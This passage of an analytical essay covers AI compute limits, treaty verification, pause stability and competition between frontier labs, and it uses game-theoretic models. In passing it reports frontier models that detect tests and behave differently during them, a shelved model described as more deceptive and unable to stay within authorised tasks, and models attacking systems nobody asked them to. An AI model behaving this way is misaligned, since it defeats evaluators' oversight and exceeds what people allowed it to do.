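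Because a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for, inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim. They would also have to look for undeclared ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, would not be enough.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what worries governments, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments as imprecise and often off target. They add that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Leaderboards also encourage developers to make their models look good, whereas a capability limit would give developers who want to stay under it a reason to make their models look worse than they are.

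*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs, track chips and restrict dangerous research. Huntington thought limits like the one on research were the hardest for governments to enforce, but without that restriction, the cap on training runs would gradually stop working.

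### The EU's threshold

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, already sets a compute threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reducing them. The threshold triggers supervision but does not limit the size of the models developers can train.

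The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When the powers took effect, it had only 36 people to evaluate models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that keeping a model in-house may not exempt it. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

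The EU's regulatory threshold for AI models dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. It should rise as training runs grow if the EU wants to supervise only the few most advanced models, but fall if the EU wants to supervise every model above a fixed level of danger, because reaching that level takes less compute each year. The Act, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it, but the reasons listed include algorithmic improvements, which suggest lowering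 it. A lower threshold would also give those 36 people many more models to examine.

### How fast a threshold wears out

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs 10^25/*a*^*t* operations to do what once took 10^25. If *a* is 3, a model could match one that was on the threshold two years earlier, using about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, a ninth of the compute.

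| Yearly saving | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a very rough range, and the two higher rates are its ends, so the true rate could be well below 16. Even so, assuming threefold looks more cautious than alarming.

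Distillation lowers the figure further. If it cuts the compute needed by another factor of five, consistent with Epoch AI's tentative "several-fold", the total falls from 1.1 × 10^24 operations to 2.2 × 10^23, or 45 times below the threshold. A regulator could try to add the compute used to train the teacher model. But a developer that copied a competitor's answers wouldn't know that number and would be very unlikely to disclose the copying.

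A training threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run a model, which can let a small model beat a much larger one. A developer could train a model just below the threshold and make up the difference when running it. Customers could do the same after a regulator had decided that the model needed no special attention. Closing this gap would mean limiting how many chips people use to run models, which would affect every ordinary customer.

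### Plan A

Plan A, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, combines most of the limits in the first table. The group published it in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve under common rules, pause in 2035 when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

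Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the two countries would enforce it. Auditors would watch the few factories that make AI chips and trace existing chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that auditors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips would then move to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. Both countries would raise a common ceiling on capabilities at the same time. Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put its cost at 0.1 to 1 percent of each new data centre.

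Plan A reverses Huntington's preference. It would steer developers towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but can't make people forget an algorithm once it is known. But it would also make developers publish their research, so any efficient new method would reach everyone. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work. The hidden 1.5 percent of chips is a slower danger, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

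Agreements also collapse for political reasons. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to achieve the deal's goals within a decade or two. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project rejects a complete shutdown of AI development partly because it thinks such an agreement would be even less stable.

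If the deal collapsed, both countries could be worse off than if they had never agreed. Kokotajlo points out that the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal, but a government that thinks its rival has already cheated will badly want to keep its own. Each country would probably need the means to destroy the other's data centres, which brings back the difficulties of deterrence by sabotage.

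Huntington noticed that the side ahead in an arms race often proposes a "holiday". Churchill repeatedly offered one to the Germans from 1912 to 1914, and they could see no advantage in it. Under Plan A, by contrast, the leader would give up its lead. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept because an enforced tie is better than losing, so the harder task is persuading Washington. Washington's motive would have to be fear of what its own AI might do. The authors give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance, and current American policy gives little reason for a higher estimate. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had backed an international body to monitor AI safety, while President Trump had called AI's existential risks a "hoax".

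### Gan's clock

Gan asks whether a pause like Plan A's could hold if both governments signed. That depends on how much time each country has to respond if the other secretly resumes development. In the example, as in Gan's equation, the follower is six months behind the leader.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres, and compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the later a secret programme starts, the more compute it has. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Counting released models, or even testing secret ones, would not reveal this change.

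Gan then sets up a game in which each government chooses whether to comply. The payoffs are the same for both.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race, so a government will comply if

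2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + e^(−*mw*) × 3.2

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months, so *m* must be at least about 0.032. Surprisingly weak monitoring is enough to make cheating a bad bet, since inspectors would need to catch only 32 percent of cheats in time. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed in about two cases out of three.

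Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two conditions give a minimum response time of 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time drops to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either government.

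| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

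Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example of a three-year pause, the game no longer applies after month 31.8, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. This does not mean that cooperation fails at that point.

Gan does not present these dates as forecasts, and the payoffs and monitoring costs are invented. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader can restart at once, and that throughout the pause the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive. If growing compute shortened that time as well, the date would fall to month 12.4. The game covers one decision at a time and ignores the value of a good reputation in later rounds, which might help cooperation last. Even when an agreement could work, the two sides may still race if each expects the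 other to cheat.

Being overtaken may also matter less than the game assumes, since the leader in Gan's simulation of a three-year pause regained first place soon after restarting. The game's result also depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. Gan's simulation puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent, compared with 40 percent in the game. At 80 percent, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

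The trend is more believable than the exact dates. As long as compute keeps growing, a secret programme gets faster and the time to respond shrinks. On Gan's numbers, Plan A's five-year pause would therefore be hard to sustain. Extending the same equation suggests that even if monitoring cost half as much, it would support the pause for only about three years. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the baseline date would move from month 18.9 to about month 41. A cap on new chips would do more for a long pause than halving the cost of inspection, but it would also deprive customers of legal AI.

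Plan A's inspectors are supposed to leave a cheat only the chips they failed to find, whereas in Gan's game a cheat can run its whole normal programme in secret. If the inspectors succeed, a cheat would progress much more slowly than in the game. But Plan A also lets followers catch up, and Gan finds that agreements between equals are harder to sustain. If a secret lead of six months were decisive between equals, no pause could be sustained at the game's baseline monitoring cost.

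### Changing the limits without reopening the deal

The AI Act relies on a review clause to update its threshold as it becomes outdated. The clause lets the Commission wait for evidence, but also lets it do nothing. Bertuzzi describes the conflict between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. A developer about to start a training run that will last several months wants to know which rules will apply when the run ends.

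An automatic formula is more predictable. The law could, for example, cut the threshold by two-thirds every January. But if the real saving were sixteenfold a year, the threshold would be 28 times too high after two years. If the formula cut too fast, it would cover harmless models and waste the regulator's time.

Every update to the limits also changes which rival is ahead. A lower cap on training runs hurts the country with more chips, while a cap on the number of chips favours the one with better chips or algorithms. Each review therefore gives the side that has grown stronger a chance to ask for more. Huntington thought a state that gave up more than its rival would need compensation on some other issue. When Chile and Argentina limited their navies in 1902, they also agreed to arbitrate their boundary disputes. The United States could relax its chip controls as part of such a bargain,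 though more chips for China would also shorten Gan's clock.

The best arrangement may be a formula that applies unless both sides agree to change it. If a review failed, the limit would keep tightening on schedule, so neither country could weaken it by refusing to negotiate. Inspectors could correct the formula each year by recording the smallest training run that had reached a fixed score on secret tests. They would need to see developers' training records, and publishing the figure would reveal how much efficiency was possible, though this would spread much less knowledge than publishing the training recipe.

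Deadlines for detecting cheating are easier to schedule, because inspectors can see data centres growing. At the start of Gan's pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so discovering a secret programme after ten months would be soon enough. Ten months would be too late a year into the pause, when the follower would need only 8.6 months. Negotiators could write a shrinking deadline into the agreement from the beginning, or set an earlier end to the pause if inspectors could not meet that deadline.

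## Constant competition and safety margins

A developer can slow down without waiting for governments to agree on limits, but it can lose first place after even a short delay. In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about six weeks' progress of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A leader that spent six more weeks on safety work could have dropped to third.

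The choice comes up again with every new model, because each may have faults and dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked. OpenAI has typically replaced its flagship after 76 days, so four weeks of testing would take more than a third as long as the model's time as flagship. A developer can reuse most of its tests and automate many of them. But annawang (2026) points out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as how they behave in large groups or over long tasks. Testing may therefore need more time even if the interval between releases stays the same.

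### What cutting corners buys

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a country gains little by giving up safety rules to move faster, because AI leads last only months. Abiri's evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. These percentages have the same problem as Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent if they come from Arena ratings.

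The earlier formula for a settled lag supports the argument better. In the example, spillover closes a tenth of the gap each month and the follower settles seven months behind. If the leader skipped enough safety work to move 10 percent faster, the lag would settle at about 7.3 months, a gain of eight days.

Between two companies that do research equally fast, the same 10 percent would turn a tie into a lead of about four weeks, longer than any of Google's three spells at the top of the index in 2025 and early 2026. The temptation to cut corners should therefore be much stronger among the American leaders than between the United States and China, even though American politicians usually cite China when they argue against regulation. If leads compound, the calculation understates the value of speed.

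### A race with disaster in it

The formal argument that racing erodes safety goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much effort to put into safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. If two teams know each other's ability, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, a team that is 0.2 ahead will choose a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, its rival could win by putting less effort into safety.

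AI developers decide how fast to move with each new model, and they can watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study a game in which two firms continually choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which reflects both technical research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk either stays constant or rises with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

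Each firm's profit depends on its own capability, *A*, and its rival's, *B*:

profit = e^(α*A* − β*B*)

where α is larger than β. A firm that races therefore raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If both race, both profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning that they slow down so that safety can keep up, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the firms run no risk.

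Suppose the risk above the threshold is a constant hazard of λ a year, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both start on the threshold with a profit of 1 a year, each firm's expected profits are worth

racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, profits grow by 0.2 a year under racing and by 0.1 under pacing. The firms do at least as well by pacing once the hazard reaches 0.1, or about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in a year.

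### Two cutoffs

That comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose together. But each firm chooses for itself, so an outcome is stable only if it is an equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard, 0.1. Below that, either firm could abandon the arrangement and earn at least as much as in a joint race, whatever its rival did. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 in the example. If a leader on the safety threshold slows down while its rival is racing to catch up, it avoids the risk for a while, but its profit grows by 0.25 a year less and its rival keeps racing anyway. The leader will therefore slow down only if the hazard is worse than the lost growth.

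The firms race when the hazard is below 0.1, and racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium when it is above 0.25. Between those values, either outcome is possible, and firms can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. With a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5 to each firm and racing only 3.3. If they race anyway, they have a 63 percent chance of disaster within five years. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, in which risk rises with distance, the leader races throughout because letting its rival catch up and then resuming the race would earn it just 1.5 percent less.

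Firms can escape this competition only if each expects the others to slow down too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei adds that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need the government's support.

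The cutoffs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured α, β or *g* for the real industry. But the example shows how much danger profit-seeking firms might accept. A one-in-five chance of disaster over three years is a hazard of about 0.074, so on these numbers the firms would race. Firms in the game consider only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to other people. In some cases, though, firms would earn more by agreeing to take turns developing past the safety threshold than by pacing.

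Starting late also makes pacing harder. If both firms are already well above the threshold, they have to give up growth and stay at risk until safety catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.2, they would wait only if safety could catch up within about 19 months. Otherwise, they would keep racing.

### If safety research depends on better models

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because it lets firms that pace move faster. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.08 and 0.20. A company that publishes a good safety method could therefore make its rivals more willing to slow down.

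The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed is doubtful, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposing argument that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, depends on more capable models. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models may be able to do some of the research. If so, slowing progress in capabilities would slow safety research too.

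Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, but that researchers can already learn plenty from today's models. That seems right for faults that current models show, such as attacking systems nobody asked them to attack. It is less reassuring about faults that may appear only in much more capable models. The game cannot settle the question because it fixes *g* in advance.

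### Hidden progress and the size of a lead

In the basic game, firms see each other's progress immediately. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can pretend to pace while it builds a lead, and its rival can't undo that lead by racing later. Longer delays in seeing a rival's progress therefore make pacing harder to sustain.

The game can also show when a leader would slow down and let its rival catch up, on the understanding that both would pace once level. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example, with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.3. It measures the lead by the time needed to build it at full speed.

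| Yearly hazard | Longest lead the leader would give up | Longest hidden delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | None |
| 0.11 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 26 months | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any | Any |

A hidden delay of four months is realistic. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before selling it, although its rivals knew the model existed. That much secrecy could prevent pacing if the hazard is only just high enough for it.

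One remedy is to let outsiders see internal models. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the game, this helps only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and Anthropic's redactions kept much of METR's October evidence from its rivals. A regular score for each company's best internal model would reveal much less about the company's methods than that evidence would, and might be enough to expose a secret race.

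### Shorter tests and conditional promises

The best-known evidence that competition has reduced testing concerns OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to check o3, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said that automated tests and other improvements had made the process more efficient. They may have, but automated tests are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

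OpenAI released o3 only 16 days after losing first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Google, which suggests competitive pressure. Still, the report concerned one company, and testing time is only a rough measure of safety, because testers may find more in a week with good tools than in a month without them.

Developers have also made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. The day before o3's release, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained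 a similar exception that applied if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

These clauses could let one careless company lower standards everywhere. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing can also keep firms pacing, provided each prefers joint pacing to a joint race. A company that knows its rivals will match any cut in safeguards has less to gain from making one.

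This works only if rivals believe the threat and agree on what would trigger it. Both clauses leave the developer to judge whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and a company that is falling behind has a reason to judge them harshly. The clauses would probably deter rivals better if an outside evaluator made that decision.

### Models held back

Developers do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

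OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. That is about OpenAI's usual interval, so the decision meant one fewer release rather than an unusually long gap. In the meantime, Google released two new flagships and Anthropic released one. The decision is good evidence that a failed safety test can still stop a release in a close race, though it doesn't show how many weaker warnings companies ignore.

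Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long initial training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment first, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects.

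*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the reassignment of staff makes it less likely that the pause is only for show.

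### Six weeks and three days

A delay can hurt a company a lot without slowing the field much. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed a training run, not its research. When the run starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

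But the estimate measures only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, or to correct a fault before it trains the next model, the benefit could far outweigh three days' delay. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it uses the time this way.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models' capabilities. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to weaken the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's simulation, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's. Both sets of figures assume that the waits continue throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

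| Wait | AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has typically replaced its flagship after 70 days, so a 90-day delay would usually leave its researchers at least one flagship behind, while a 14-day delay would barely change which model they use. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

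The criticism is fair if the aim is to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger, since both waits are far shorter than that. But two weeks is long enough to find out whether a company can follow such a rule and whether evaluators can check that it has, which would be useful to know before anyone tried a longer wait.

### Do leaders use a lead to be careful?

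In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead leaves more room for caution. Amodei makes a similar argument about China. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei also thinks a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices. He writes that when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, other companies become much more interested in it.

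In Fudenberg and Koh's game, by contrast, the leaders with the most to lose are the least willing to slow down, because a lead is a continuing source of profit and slowing down erodes it over time. In the example with a hazard of 0.11, a leader two months ahead would let its rival catch up, but one seven months ahead would keep racing. The results differ because the winner in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's game can use up its whole lead on safety and still take the prize.

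Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's own safety practices are inadequate. Anthropic's release record gives this objection some support. After Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, Anthropic released its next two flagships at intervals of 84 and 69 days, close to its usual pace.

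The two recent delays fit the more hopeful view a little better. OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or near the front when they held models back, and Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after Fable 5.2 had taken the top score. But a company far behind has no frontier model to hold back, so these cases can't show that leading made either company more careful. A lead lets a company delay a release with less risk of falling behind, but the company still needs a reason to delay, such as a failed test or fear of its own models.

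Even a willing leader may not have enough time. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei is more optimistic about what a year or two could achieve. If Lifland is right, a seven-month lead would help with particular precautions, such as better security, but could not replace an agreement.

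Better records would help settle whether leads are good for safety. For each model, an evaluator could record when training ended, when employees began using it, how long outsiders tested it and which problems remained at release. If the same company tested longer when it was further ahead, that would support the case for longer leads, especially if it also fixed more problems. If it instead released models sooner or moved safety staff back to capabilities work, it would be using its lead to move faster.

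Anthropic's delay is an early test. Suppose OpenAI or Google takes a clear lead before January. If Anthropic then starts training without meeting its own standards, competitive pressure will be the most likely explanation. If it instead waits longer than six weeks because the security work isn't finished, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the original announcement.
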